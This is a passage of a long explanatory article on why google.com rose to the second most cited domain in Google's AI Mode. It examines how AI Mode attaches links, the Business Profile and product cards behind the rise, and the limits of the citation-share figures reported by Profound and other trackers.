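# Google as the second most cited source in its own AI Mode

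## What AI Mode is and how it attaches links to its answers

Profound, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI search, reported in July 2026 that google.com had become the second most cited domain in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Almost all the rise came from two kinds of card that Google hosts, one for local businesses and one for products.

In this field, a citation is any link that an AI answer displays, whether in its text, on a card or in a side panel. The word is a little misleading because, unlike a footnote in a history book, a link in AI Mode doesn't necessarily show where the words beside it came from. The significance of google.com's rise therefore depends on how AI Mode processes a question and selects the links to display.

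### AI Mode, ordinary results and AI Overviews

AI Mode returns a written answer with links attached, whereas an ordinary Google search returns a ranked list of links and leaves the reading to the user. It has its own tab, next to Images, Videos and Shopping, and it accepts follow-up questions, so a user can ask about dentists and then which of them have parking. According to PPC Land's *AI Mode*, an explainer from a marketing news site, Google built it for long, comparative questions that used to take four or five separate searches. People seem to use it that way. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reported from the October 2026 earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones and that one in five involves voice, an image or a document.

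AI Overviews, a separate feature, are the generated summaries that Google automatically places above ordinary search results. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a documentation page that the company has since replaced, an overview appears only where Google's systems rate it as a useful addition to the ordinary results, and often none appears. Khromova (2025), in *AI Mode research*, put 10,000 US keywords through both features in June 2025 for SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking software. AI Mode answered 9,734 of them, while AI Overviews appeared for 4,368.

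AI Overviews and AI Mode have since become harder to distinguish. A user reading an overview can "dive deeper" and continue in AI Mode with the same question. In July, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. By October, Kanchwala reported, the company was merging traditional Search into it as well. Outside companies still measure AI Mode separately, and Profound's finding covers only AI Mode.

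### How widely people use it

Google announced AI Mode on 5 March 2025, according to the references in Seobility's *Google AI Mode*, and ran it as an experiment for about three months. It opened to the US public that May at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, according to Solis in *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*. By late August it was available in English in 180 countries. In the autumn Search Engine Journal reported more than 75 million daily users and a rollout across 40 languages. Google's help page listed more than 90 languages in June 2026, and in July Pichai put monthly users above 1 billion.

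AI Mode's share of all searches is much smaller than that last number suggests. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reported in December that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in the October dataset of Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. The average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

A billion monthly users and 6.8% of searches can both be right, because the first figure includes anyone who opened AI Mode even once in the month, perhaps by tapping through from an AI Overview, while the second is a share of searches. The second figure also comes from Similarweb's dataset, not Google's logs. AI Overviews reach further. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reports Similarweb's finding that they appear on nearly four in ten US searches. A change in AI Mode's links therefore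 affects a modest share of Google's traffic, though that share has grown quickly.

### From a question to an answer

Google has published enough to trace most of how AI Mode handles a question such as "Which dentists near me are open on Saturday?", but not enough to predict which links the answer will include.

A model first generates a set of searches related to the user's question, and Google's systems run them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out in its current guide for site owners. In the guide's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the extra searches might look for the best herbicides or ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the dentist question, they might cover Saturday opening hours in the user's town, practices that take new patients, and weekend emergency care. The guide doesn't give the number of searches run for each question.

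When a user writes "near me", Google has to work out where that is. Khromova saw AI Mode fit its answers to the user's location even when the query didn't name a place. For adults who have switched on history and personalised recommendations, Google also uses past searches and activity in Google Maps, so two people on the same street who ask for a dentist could get different results.

Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages relevant to the question from the Search index, the catalogue of web pages that also supplies ordinary results. The system gives these pages to the model so that it doesn't have to rely only on what it retained from training. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. A page qualifies if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. Google set no further technical requirement in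 its older documentation, but in the current guide it also requires the site to take part in Search's generative AI features through Search Console, its dashboard for site owners.

Web pages are only part of what the system can draw on. On its help page Google describes the simultaneous searches as running across "multiple data sources", and Google's *AI Mode starter kit* names one of them, the Knowledge Graph, which is Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Two other stores matter more for the cards in Profound's report:

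- Google Business Profiles hold the details of local businesses, such as opening hours, location, photos and customer reviews.
- Google Merchant Center is the service through which shops send Google feeds of the products they sell.

Google tells site owners that AI answers can include product listings and information about local businesses, and that both services can help them appear there. For example, a dental practice may publish its Saturday hours on its own website and in a field of its Business Profile, where software can read them without interpreting prose. The guide has no rule for which version prevails when the two disagree.

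A model from Gemini, Google's family of AI models, then writes the answer. The models used change often. In AI Overviews, a customised Gemini model works with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, according to Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025). AI Mode ran on a custom version of Gemini 2.5 when it launched in the US. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 every user had access to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and subscribers to Google's paid Pro and Ultra plans could also use Gemini 4 Carbon.

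AI Mode's header no longer names the model in use, which may matter to anyone who counts links. According to Google's older documentation, AI Mode and AI Overviews show different links because they use different models and techniques. The choice of model might also affect the links within AI Mode, but observers can no longer tell from the header which model produced a given answer.

Google says AI Mode's answers include prominent, clickable links to web pages that "support the information in the response". If its systems have too little confidence in the quality of a generated answer, AI Mode may show a set of web links instead.

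### Where the links appear

The dentist's answer could display links in several places, and they do not all lead to the same kind of thing.

| Place | What it might hold in the dentist example | What a click opens |
|---|---|---|
| In the text | A phrase linked to a local directory | The directory's page |
| On a card | The name of a practice, with its rating and hours | A Google-hosted panel about the practice |
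| In a side panel | The practice's own site, a health service page, a review site | Those pages |
| In a short list styled like ordinary results | Two to ten web pages | Those pages |

On 4 December 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* that Google had added a fifth place for links, a website card shown for searches such as "Apple". The card looks much like the top listing of an ordinary results page and sometimes appears without a generated answer below it. Rajan Patel, Google's vice-president of engineering for Search, said that Google intended to show an answer as well and that the missing ones might be a bug.

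The most detailed outside count of how often links appear in each place is a year and a half old. Of the 122,617 links that Khromova recorded in June 2025, 90.8% were in a separate block to the right of the answer, 8.9% were in the text, and 0.3% were in lists that imitate ordinary results. She had no separate category for cards. She counted nearly all links to business profiles as links in the text, because users open the profile panel by clicking on something inside the answer.

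That choice shows a sharp difference between google.com and other domains. About 98% of google.com's links were in the text, compared with about 3.5% for all other domains combined, calculated from her counts. Nearly all of the other domains' remaining links were at the side. Google.com therefore had a small minority of all links but a majority of those inside the answers. The cards have changed since then. Search Engine Land's *Google is AI Mode's No. 2 most-cited domain*, from July 2026, describes business profiles appearing as panels within the answer, showing hours, photos, location and reviews before the user reaches the company's own site.

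Suppose the dentist answer names three practices, each with a card, and lists six web pages in the side panel. A tracker, a company that submits many such questions and counts the links in the answers, would record nine citations. Three of them belong to google.com, giving it a citation share of one third for this answer. A count by domain assigns each link to the site that hosts its destination, so the cards count toward google.com even though they are about the dentists, who may well have typed in the opening hours themselves.

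### Why a link need not be the origin of a sentence

In its older documentation, Google said that while the system is generating a response, its models "identify more supporting web pages", which lets Google display a wider and more varied set of links than a classic search would. A page added at that stage can agree with a sentence without having contributed to it, though other links may well lead to pages the model read and took facts from. The current guide no longer includes that passage and describes the model as working from the retrieved pages. It still uses the word "support" for the relation between page and answer, and a page can support a claim that came from somewhere else.

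A statement in an answer could also come from the model's training rather than the linked page. Retrieval adds to what a model has already learned without replacing it, so a sentence such as "many practices keep Saturday mornings for urgent cases" might not draw on any page fetched that day. The source could also be a database. If the answer says that a practice opens at nine on Saturday, the time may have come from a Business Profile field, while the link beside it goes to the practice's homepage. Or the model may have taken the time from the homepage, while the link opens the Business Profile card. The displayed answer looks the same in both cases.

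Google warns on its help page that AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context, and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

A rise in google.com citations therefore shows that AI Mode displayed more links to Google-hosted destinations, but not whether its written answers also came to rely more on Google's own data.

### What outsiders have inferred

Google does not explain in its guide how the system chooses among pages that would all support a sentence, or when it uses a card instead of a web page. Outsiders have tried to infer this from the links, but their conclusions deserve more caution than the steps above.

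Khromova compared AI Mode's links with the ordinary top ten results for the same queries and found that only 14% of the exact addresses matched. She concluded that AI Mode works by different rules from ordinary ranking, but Google says its AI features rest on its core ranking systems. Much of the disagreement may arise because AI Mode splits a question into several hidden searches. A page that ranks first for "dentist Saturday opening hours" might not be in the top ten for the question the user typed. If AI Mode linked to that page, Khromova would have counted a mismatch even though the ordinary ranking system had picked it. Settling the matter would require comparing AI Mode's links with the results for the hidden searches, and her study used only the results for the original keywords.

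Her comparison of AI Mode with AI Overviews needs a similar correction. The two features shared 10.7% of their exact addresses on average, which she took as a sign of major differences in how they select sources, though she allowed that AI Mode's instability might skew the result. It surely does, because when she ran the same keywords through AI Mode three times on one day, any two runs shared only about 19% of their addresses. Against that baseline, 10.7% still points to a difference between the features, but a much smaller one than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

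Her firmest finding is that the links change from run to run, since she just had to repeat the question to test it. Only 9.2% of addresses appeared in all three runs, and for about a fifth of the keywords the three answers had no address in common. She got similar results with and without a logged-in Google account, so personal history is unlikely to be the main cause. One plausible cause is that the model generates somewhat different searches each time, though nobody outside Google can check this from the links alone.

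The person looking for a dentist may therefore see a different set of pages if they ask again ten minutes later. Totals by domain are far steadier. Across the three runs, google.com's share of citations stayed between 5.5% and 5.7%, even as the individual links kept changing. A tracker with enough questions can thus measure a domain's share fairly well, but only for the questions it asks.

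## What the July 2026 report measured

In Profound's data, google.com's share of citations in AI Mode rose 8.4-fold between 15 April and 30 June 2026, making it the second most cited domain. Profound published the result in a short post for marketers, with a chart that splits google.com's share by "subpath", the part of a web address after the domain name. Two subpaths account for almost all of the rise. Profound identifies google.com/searchviewer/ with Business Profile cards and google.com/search? with product panels.

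The marketing press had picked up the story by mid-July, and some of the coverage changed the meaning of the 8.4 figure. Profound's post mixes a count of links with a theory about how those links affect company websites. The count is the stronger part, though Profound explains little about how it counted the links.

### The company and its data

In February, Fortune's *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million* (2026) described Profound as an 18-month-old start-up with fewer than 120 employees and a valuation of $1 billion. *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by September investors had put in another $180 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion. In its February funding announcement, Profound (2026) said it had more than 700 enterprise customers, including over a tenth of the Fortune 500.

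These customers want to know how AI services describe them. According to Profound's *Answer Engine Insights Overview*, the company sends prompts to services such as ChatGPT every day and stores the responses. A customer can see how often the answers mention its brand, in what tone, and how it compares with competitors. The product also ranks the domains and pages that the answers link to most.

Customers can tailor some of the prompt questions to their own business. Profound's software supplies the other prompts, which always name the customer, in the form "Evaluate [your brand] on [topic]". Each prompt runs once a day on each service the customer has set up. According to its glossary, Profound calculates citation share by dividing a source's citations by all citations, as in the dentist example.

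Profound also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells help with AI visibility and benefits from news that the rules of visibility have changed. Its post advises brands to fill in missing profile fields, replace stale photos and answer their reviews, because AI Mode now shows people the Google card first. This interest is a reason to want the full method, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

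### Two addresses and 32 million instances

The searchviewer address is fairly specific, and Profound ties it to one type of card. The other address, google.com/search?, is more of a problem because the addresses of ordinary Google results pages start the same way. A tracker that looked only at this part of the address couldn't tell a product panel from a link to another page of search results. Profound may have used the rest of the address to separate them, or checked what the links opened, but it doesn't explain this in its post. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Is Citing More Google-Hosted Pages* attributes the growth mostly to the two cards and not to links to results pages. That's a fair reading of Profound's labels, but it depends on those labels being right.

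Profound analysed more than 32 million searchviewer "instances" to find out which industries the change affected most. Search Engine Land put the number in its note about the data, where it could be mistaken for the size of the whole study. Fernandez (2026), in *Google.com has become AI Mode's No. 2 most-cited domain*, called searchviewer the address pattern behind AI Mode itself, but in Profound's account it is the address of Business Profile cards. The 32 million therefore excludes the product panels and all links to other websites.

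Profound doesn't define an instance, but the term most naturally means one card link in one recorded answer. If a prompt about dentists ran every day from 15 April to 30 June and returned the same practice each time, that practice alone would account for 77 instances, so the 32 million total is not a count of businesses. Spread evenly over the period, it comes to about 416,000 instances a day.

Profound names five sectors as most disrupted, without giving figures: hospitality and travel, home services, restaurants and dining, real estate, and healthcare. The list is plausible, since people tend to choose a plumber or a restaurant near home, but it could also reflect who buys Profound's product. If many of its customers are hotel chains, Profound will run many prompts about hotels and collect many hotel cards. Separating the two effects would require the number of cards per hundred prompts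 in each sector.

### What an 8.4-fold rise could amount to

Profound's text gives the multiple by which google.com's share of citations grew, but not the starting or final percentage. The same multiple could describe a rise from about 1.2% to 10% or from about 0.6% to 5%. Either final share would be noticeable, but the difference would matter to a business hoping for visitors, such as a dental practice.

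The second most cited domain can't hold more than half of all citations, since the leader has at least as many, so google.com must have started below 6%. Its starting share must have been well below that, because dozens of other domains are cited too.

This limit suggests that Profound was counting something different from at least one other tracker. Search Engine Journal cites SE Ranking data from March that put Google at 17% of 1.3 million AI Mode citations. Multiplying 17% by 8.4 gives 143%, which is impossible for a share, so Profound's figure for April must have been far lower than SE Ranking's for March. A real fall of that size in a few weeks seems much less likely than a difference in the questions asked or the links counted. The rankings also differ, as *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Mode (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) puts google.com first.

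The text of Profound's post doesn't name the most cited domain or give the total number of citations. Gigazine, a Japanese news site, puts the total at 1.44 billion. If that number and the 32 million cover the same answers, searchviewer links made up about 2.2% of all citations.

This 2.2% isn't comparable with the 5% or 10% above, because it is an average over eleven weeks in which the share was climbing. A share that rose in a straight line from almost nothing and averaged 2.2% would end at about 4.4%. The end point would be higher if most of the rise came late, and lower if it came early. Product panels would add to that figure. An end point above 4% is therefore a reasonable guess for google.com as a whole, but it relies on a total that isn't in Profound's own text and assumes that both counts cover the same data.

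### A larger share is not the same as more links

Profound reported that google.com's share of AI Mode citations rose 8.4 times. Search Engine Land and Fernandez both described this as an increase in the number of citations, which could have grown by more or less than that, depending on how the total changed.

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 citations from April, 119 go to google.com, a share of 1.19%. An 8.4-fold rise brings that share to 10%. Each row of the table ends at 10%.

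| What happens to the total | All citations in June | Links to google.com | Growth in google.com's links | Links to other domains (9,881 in April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles | 20,000 | 2,000 | 16.8-fold | 18,000 |
| It stays the same | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8.4-fold | 9,000 |
| It halves | 5,000 | 500 | 4.2-fold | 4,500 |
| AI Mode adds cards and removes nothing | 10,979 | 1,098 | 9.2-fold | 9,881 |

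The coverage is right only in the second row. Totals can rise because a tracker signs up new customers and runs more prompts, or because AI Mode attaches more links to each answer. Share is the better measure here because running more prompts doesn't by itself increase it.

The last row matters most to website owners. Here AI Mode keeps every existing link and adds Google's cards alongside them, so the other domains' combined share drops from 98.8% to 90% even though they lose no links. An 8.4-fold rise in google.com's share could therefore occur whether or not the cards replaced links to company sites. Profound could show which happened by publishing the number of links to other domains per answer in April and in June.

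### What Profound left out

Profound doesn't publish the prompts behind the figure, how many there were, or the countries and languages in which they ran. It also doesn't say whether the study used customers' prompts or a separate set, or whether the set stayed the same for all eleven weeks. Profound presumably has some of this information, since customers can already break down their brand's visibility by country, according to its *Interpret Answer Engine Insights*.

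A changing set of prompts could raise google.com's share without any change in AI Mode, though probably not by this much. Suppose cards supply a third of the citations in local answers, as in the dentist example, and none anywhere else. Local answers would have to grow from 3.6% to 30% of all citations in the data for the mix of prompts alone to lift google.com from 1.2% to 10%. The mix in a tracker with hundreds of large customers is unlikely to change that much between April and June. Chance is even less likely to explain the rise, because google.com's share moved so little when Khromova ran the same keywords three times in a day.

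A change in how Profound counts is harder to rule out. The cards open as panels inside the answer, so a tracker's software has to recognise them as links before it can record them. If Profound's software started recognising them in May, google.com would have risen sharply in the ranking even if users saw the same cards as before. There is no evidence that this happened, and Profound attributes the rise to "recent updates" to AI Mode. But it doesn't identify the updates or say whether its counting rules stayed the same. It also doesn't say whether a card that appears twice in one answer counts once or twice.

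Other work with the same data has disclosed more. The *AI Citation Trends Report* from Tinuiti, a marketing agency that tracks citations through Profound's platform, lists nine categories of prompt, from apparel and beauty to transportation and logistics. Tinuiti also warns that its counts for AI Overviews can shift with how often the tracking software gets an overview to appear, because Google doesn't show one for every search. This problem should be small in AI Mode, which answers nearly every query.

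Tinuiti also found that the combined share of Business Profile and product cards in AI Overviews citations quadrupled from the third quarter to the fourth. This lends some support to Profound's findings, since the same two cards gained share in a second Google feature and across a disclosed range of topics. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because a fault in how Profound records card links could affect both sets of figures.

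The direction of Profound's finding is probably right, but the exact multiple is less reliable. Google ranked second among cited sources for Profound's prompts, which may not resemble what the public types into AI Mode.

### From links to lost visits

Profound also makes claims that go beyond its counts. It describes the cards as a brand's new main landing page, "completely bypassing traditional organic click-throughs" to company homepages. It tells brands that AI Mode no longer sends people who ask about their industry or products to their site. For product questions, it says AI Mode increasingly defaults to the panel instead of a direct click to a shop. It also sees the product panels as an early look at Google's plans for buying inside its AI services, but Google hasn't confirmed that link.

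None of this follows from citation share. Profound's data come from prompts that its own software submits, so they don't record whether people choose a restaurant or buy shoes. To show that the cards bypass homepages, Profound would need to know what people clicked before and after the cards became common. Even showing that the cards replaced homepage links would require the comparison of April and June links described above.

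The post isn't consistent on this point either. According to its summary, winning the click "now takes one more step", and customers look at the reviews on the card before deciding whether to continue to the company's site. That claim is milder and more believable. A person who taps a dentist's card and then the website button still reaches the website, one step later than before. Some people will stop at the card because it already gave them the opening hours, and others will go on, but a count of cards doesn't show how many do each.

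Search Engine Journal cautioned that citation share measures what AI Mode links to, not where traffic goes, so a rise for google.com doesn't necessarily mean that other websites lost visits. It also cautioned that a business that follows Profound's advice to improve its profile may appear in the card, but that the citation isn't evidence of a click or a sale.

Google doesn't appear to have answered the report. Neither Search Engine Journal nor Search Engine Land quotes a reply, and Fernandez noted on 16 July that Google had published nothing to confirm the figures. The closest thing to a company position is *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, which Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in August 2025, months before the rise that Profound measured. Reid was answering general worries about website traffic, and wrote that Google sends billions of clicks to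 the web every day and is "committed to prioritizing the web" in its AI features.

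## Local searches and Business Profile cards

In an example from the documentation of cloro, a company that gives developers automated access to AI Mode, a request for the best ramen restaurants in Tokyo brings google.com citations into the answer. According to cloro, place cards appear when AI Mode detects local intent, meaning that the user wants a business or an attraction in a particular area.

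Each card in cloro's data has a name, a category, a star rating, the number of reviews, a price level, an address, a small photo and a status such as "Open now". It also has one link, which a tracker would count as a citation. The link starts with google.com/viewer/place and ends with a code that identifies the place in Google's database. SearchApi's *Google AI Mode API*, the documentation of a similar service, shows the same kind of link for "Burgers near me" in New York. Neither sample card includes the business's own web address. The citation goes to google.com regardless of the quality of the restaurant's site, and presumably would even if the restaurant had no site.

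It's less clear how AI Mode picks the restaurants. Google tells business owners on a help page that it uses their information to find relevant local results in Search and Maps, so a hair salon that has entered its hours might appear for "salons open now". PPC Land's *Google Business Profile in Gemini now works for multi-location accounts* reports that Google's generative features pull Business Profile listings into their answers. Neither source explains how AI Mode chooses between two salons that are both open.

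### How much of a local answer links to Google

The most detailed count comes from Fisher's (2026) *AI Overviews and AI Mode both cite local businesses*, a study for Steady Demand, an agency that manages Business Profiles for clients. In August 2026, Fisher ran 3,998 questions through AI Mode, covering ten trades in 50 US metropolitan areas. About half were requests for a business, such as "Best plumber in Phoenix, AZ", and the rest were requests for information, such as what a plumber costs.

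| Where AI Mode's citations went | Questions asking for a business | Questions asking for information |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps or a Business Profile | 79.8% | 22.7% |
| The business's own website | 12.8% | 42.3% |

The questions that asked for a business produced 40,883 citations. Each answer had about 20, and about 16 of those went to Google. An answer may link to the same profile more than once, so the 16 citations may cover fewer businesses. In June 2025, Khromova found 6,824 profile links across the 902 answers that had any, or about 7.6 per answer. She used different keywords, so the comparison is loose, but her finding fits Profound's account of answers filling up with cards.

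AI Overviews showed nearly the opposite pattern in Fisher's test, where 3.1% of their citations for local questions went to Google Maps or Business Profiles and 70.7% went to businesses' own sites.

Fisher corrected the study on 9 September, after an independent review. The share for businesses' own sites had been 19.7% before the correction. The corrected share is still rough because the category includes whatever the classifier couldn't place elsewhere. An audit found about 11.7% of the remaining entries in the wrong category. The Google share is more reliable because software can recognise a Google address directly.

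A critique on an AI search reference site, *Steady Demand Local Citations Study (2026)*, raises a different objection, that Fisher decided before counting whether a link to a dentist's Google profile would count as citing Google or the dentist. Any count by domain involves the same choice, including Profound's. The critique also points out that nobody else has published a breakdown of AI Mode's local citations by type of source, so the 79.8% comes from one company's test in one month.

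### What a click opens

Clicking a business's name or photo in AI Mode opens its Google profile rather than its website, according to BrightLocal, a local-search marketing company. When Khromova clicked a card in 2025, a panel opened on the right with the business's name, address, phone number, reviews and photos. A "More about" button at the bottom led to a Google results page for the business.

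A profile can also offer several ways to reach the business:

| Route | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| Website link | The business's own site |
| Call button | The business's telephone |
| Directions button | A route to the premises |
| Menu or services link | One page that the owner chooses |
| Links for appointments, reservations, food orders and shopping orders | Up to ten pages in each category |
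| Chat | A text message or an app such as WhatsApp |

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Local Profile AI Mode History Button* (2025) shows the call and directions buttons in the local panel of ordinary Search. Google lets owners add the menu, booking and ordering links themselves. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profiles Gains Place Page Attributes* (2026) reports that the chat option appeared in March. These are features of profiles in Search and Maps, and the panel in AI Mode may not show all of them for every business.

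Google uses automated crawlers to check some of these links, at most once a day, and may remove any that the crawlers can't open. A restaurant whose booking page blocks crawlers could lose the link from its profile even though the page works for diners.

Customers don't always need a link, because Google can contact several businesses on their behalf to ask about prices and availability, for example for a haircut or a car service. Each business then receives an enquiry from someone who may never have opened its website.

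### Where the card's contents come from

The owner supplies only part of a profile. Google lists four sources:

- public information, such as text that its crawlers find on the business's own site
- data that it licenses from other companies
- contributions from users, including owners who have claimed their profiles
- information from Google's own interactions with the place.

The Saturday hours on a dentist's card might come from the owner, the phone number from the practice's website and the photo of the waiting room from a patient. Google tells owners to expect this, and gives the example of a restaurant profile with a menu link the manager didn't add and customers' photos of their meals.

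Google also writes some descriptions itself. A sample on its developer page *AI-powered place summaries* describes a Chicago sushi restaurant as a casual place with all-you-can-eat food. Apps that show these summaries must label them "Summarized with Gemini", and each summary comes with a link for reporting a problem. It's unclear whether the same text appears on AI Mode's cards.

Anyone who thinks a profile is wrong can suggest an edit or flag the profile for removal. Google has separate procedures for complaints under European data protection law and for other legal requests. Owners who have claimed a profile can edit it through Search or Maps. Some can now manage it by chatting with Gemini, though Google doesn't yet offer that in the European Economic Area or the UK.

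A locksmith whose Business Profile lists the wrong main category may not appear when someone needs a locksmith, and a shop that lists the wrong hours may appear and attract customers when it is closed. Google also passes profile information to other websites and apps, so the wrong hours can appear outside AI Mode too.

There is little evidence on how much errors in a Business Profile hurt a business. Localogy's *Google Clarifies How AI Search Actually Finds Local Businesses* (2026) interprets Google's guide for site owners as meaning that wrong hours, a wrong address or a wrong category can reduce a business's visibility in AI answers. That's plausible, especially for the category, which already matters in ordinary local ranking. But Fisher, who recommends keeping the same fields accurate, didn't test which of them affect AI Mode. Profound goes further and says customers will quickly abandon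 a neglected panel for a competitor in the same answer. Some surely do, but Profound's data don't cover customer behavior.

Missing information has a more visible effect in Google Maps, which now uses AI to answer questions about a business. When the AI has too little information about the place to answer, users get a reply saying so, according to Whitespark's *How to teach Google's AI about your business*.

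Google's local data may still be better than its competitors'. Near Media's *Local AI Study, AI Mode Onramp, G-Queries Down, Squandered Tech Trust* summarises a test by the marketing company SOCi, which found considerable errors in AI services' local information but far fewer in Gemini's than in ChatGPT's or Perplexity's. SOCi tested Gemini, not AI Mode, which may do better or worse. PPC Land describes Business Profiles as the main store of data behind Gemini, Search and Maps, which would help explain why Gemini made fewer errors.

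### When the searchviewer address appeared

The card links in cloro's and SearchApi's samples start with google.com/viewer/place, but the ones Profound counted start with google.com/searchviewer/. The older form was probably in use around 30 September 2025, the date of the dated examples in SearchApi's documentation. The newer form was in use by the end of June 2026. Both addresses belong to cards about places, so the newer one probably replaced the older, though the two may have overlapped for a while. Google doesn't appear to have announced a change.

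A new web address can't by itself explain the rise Profound reported. Both the old and new addresses are on google.com, so replacing one with the other wouldn't change the domain's total. The switch could matter only if Profound's software had missed the older links and then started detecting the newer ones.

In SE Ranking's data from February 2026, Business Profiles received 36.1% of the links to google.com, or about 6.3% of all citations. That is more than google.com's entire share could have been in Profound's April data. Profound's software may have missed card links, or its customers may ask fewer local questions. The number of viewer/place links in Profound's April data would largely settle which explanation is right.

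The SE Ranking figures also help date the growth in cards. Profile links were about 5.6% of all citations in Khromova's data from June 2025, so their share had barely grown by February. Google's overall share had roughly tripled in that time, but Search Engine Journal's *AI Mode Data, Ask Maps & Branded Queries Go Live* reports that more of the Google links now led to its own results pages. If Profound is right about the cards, most of their growth came in spring 2026.

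### Why local intent matters in the five sectors

Profound's list has five sectors: hospitality and travel, home services, restaurants, real estate and healthcare. In all of them, either the customer goes to a particular place or someone comes to the customer, so distance matters. People choosing a plumber or a restaurant want to know whether the business is close and open and what other customers thought, and the card has a field for each of these. The card wouldn't help much with comparing pension plans, because that requires an explanation.

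A user can have local intent without being nearby, as when a traveller in Oslo asks for a hotel in Lisbon. Hotel searches can also lead to Google's own travel service, which accounted for 137 of the links in Khromova's data.

Fisher's results support part of Profound's list. Seven of the ten trades were home services. Google received between 76.5% and 85.1% of the local citations in six of them, and 65.4% in the seventh, house cleaning. Dentists had the highest share, at 88.0%, and personal injury lawyers the lowest, at 43.4%. The share varied much less by location than by trade, ranging from 71.2% to 84.8% across metropolitan areas. Fisher didn't test hotels, restaurants or estate agents, so the study can't confirm the other three sectors.

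Healthcare is probably too broad a label. Someone with a toothache wants an appointment, but someone who searches for a medical speciality may want to know what the specialist treats. A test in May 2026 suggests that AI Mode handles these searches differently.

### Which businesses get a card

According to *AI Assistants Are Choosing Local Businesses For Your Customers* (Southern, 2026), AI assistants now narrow a local search to a few businesses before the customer reaches any website. A business therefore needs to know whether it is included, because ranking well in ordinary local results doesn't guarantee a place among them.

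Local SEO Data (2026), which sells access to local search data, compared AI Mode with the Local Pack, the list of nearby businesses in Google's ordinary results. Between 20 and 22 May it ran 1,120 searches in both, covering 13 US cities and seven kinds of business: plumbers, dentists, heating and cooling firms, chiropractors, lawyers, restaurants and medical specialists. Of the businesses in the Local Pack, 71.5% also appeared in AI Mode's answer to the same search, with a 95% confidence interval of 69.2% to 73.8%. For the top three businesses from each, the overlap fell to 48%.

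The 28.5% figure doesn't support the claim, also in the company's press release, that anyone who watches only the Local Pack misses roughly 30% of the competitors visible in Google's AI results. If the Local Pack lists ten dentists, and AI Mode shows seven of them plus seven others, AI Mode omits 30% of the Local Pack's dentists, but someone watching only the Local Pack misses half of the dentists in AI Mode. The study found 999 businesses that appeared only in AI Mode, but calculating the percentage missed requires the total number of businesses that AI Mode showed.

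Some of the gap may come from answers with no business listings. "Divorce lawyer" produced no listings in any of the ten cities where the company tried it, while "divorce lawyer near me" produced them in all ten. Across the whole study, adding "near me" produced listings in all 38 cases where the bare keyword had none. For lawyers and medical specialists, AI Mode more often showed educational content instead of listings. This matters for google.com's citation share because two trackers could study the same trade in the same cities and get very different numbers of cards, depending on whether they add "near me" to the query.

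AI Mode's changing results, which also complicated Khromova's comparisons, probably account for another part. The businesses shown for a given search changed over the three days, although the broad patterns held. A dentist missing on Wednesday might reappear on Thursday, so the 28.5% doesn't reliably measure how many businesses AI Mode leaves out permanently.

Review counts might explain some of AI Mode's choices. Businesses that appeared only in AI Mode had a median review count 49% higher than those that appeared only in the Local Pack. Among plumbers, the medians were 546 and 125. But lawyers and medical specialists in AI Mode had fewer reviews, so a preference for heavily reviewed businesses can't fully explain the choices. Even among plumbers, reviews may not be the cause, since a firm with 546 reviews has probably also been in business longer and been mentioned on more websites.

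## Product searches and product panels

The product panel is the other card behind google.com's rise. A Business Profile describes one business, but dozens of shops may sell the same phone case, so Google has to combine many sellers' data into a single panel. Profound reported that AI Mode increasingly shows these panels when people ask about product comparisons, compatibility or specifications.

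Such questions suit a database because many of the answers are facts that have their own field, such as a price, a size or the phone model that a case fits. Others take more work, as in Google's example of a shopper who wants a red puffer coat that is cropped, shiny, lightweight, on sale and suitable for extreme weather. The colour and price may be in the listings, but Google's software also uses descriptions, reviews and YouTube videos to assess how the coat performs in the cold. The result is a short list of specific products, and AI Mode can attach a card to each.

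### Feeds, crawled pages and matching offers

Google keeps its product data in the Shopping Graph, a database of products and their sellers. A listing is one product at one seller; Google's example is a Clinique foundation in the shade "Spice" at Sephora's Fifth Avenue store in New York. In January 2026, Google's *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail* put the total at over 50 billion listings, with more than 2 billion refreshed every hour. At that rate, Google updates the average listing about once a day, though it probably refreshes popular products more often.

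Google can get the data from a feed, which is a file of products that a retailer uploads to Merchant Center, or by crawling the retailer's web pages. Crawling works better when a page includes structured data, which are labels in the page's code that mark which number is the price and which is the shipping cost. A small shop can also have Merchant Center build its feed automatically from its crawled pages.

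Google recommends uploaded feeds for larger shops and those whose stock changes often. Its crawler may miss some products, and Google doesn't guarantee how soon it will process a change on a page. A feed can update hourly and can include information that isn't on the website, such as the stock in each physical store. But when a product sells out, the shop's website usually shows this immediately, while Merchant Center may still list it as available for some time. Google offers a setting that lets Merchant Center correct its listings from the website.

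To put several sellers in one panel, Google has to recognise that they are selling the same product. Google's *About unique product identifiers* explains that manufacturers assign identifying codes to their products, so two retailers selling the same product should submit the same codes. The main code is the Global Trade Item Number, usually found with the barcode. A manufacturer's part number and the brand name also help. Each colour or size needs its own number, so a small green T-shirt has a different number from a small yellow one.

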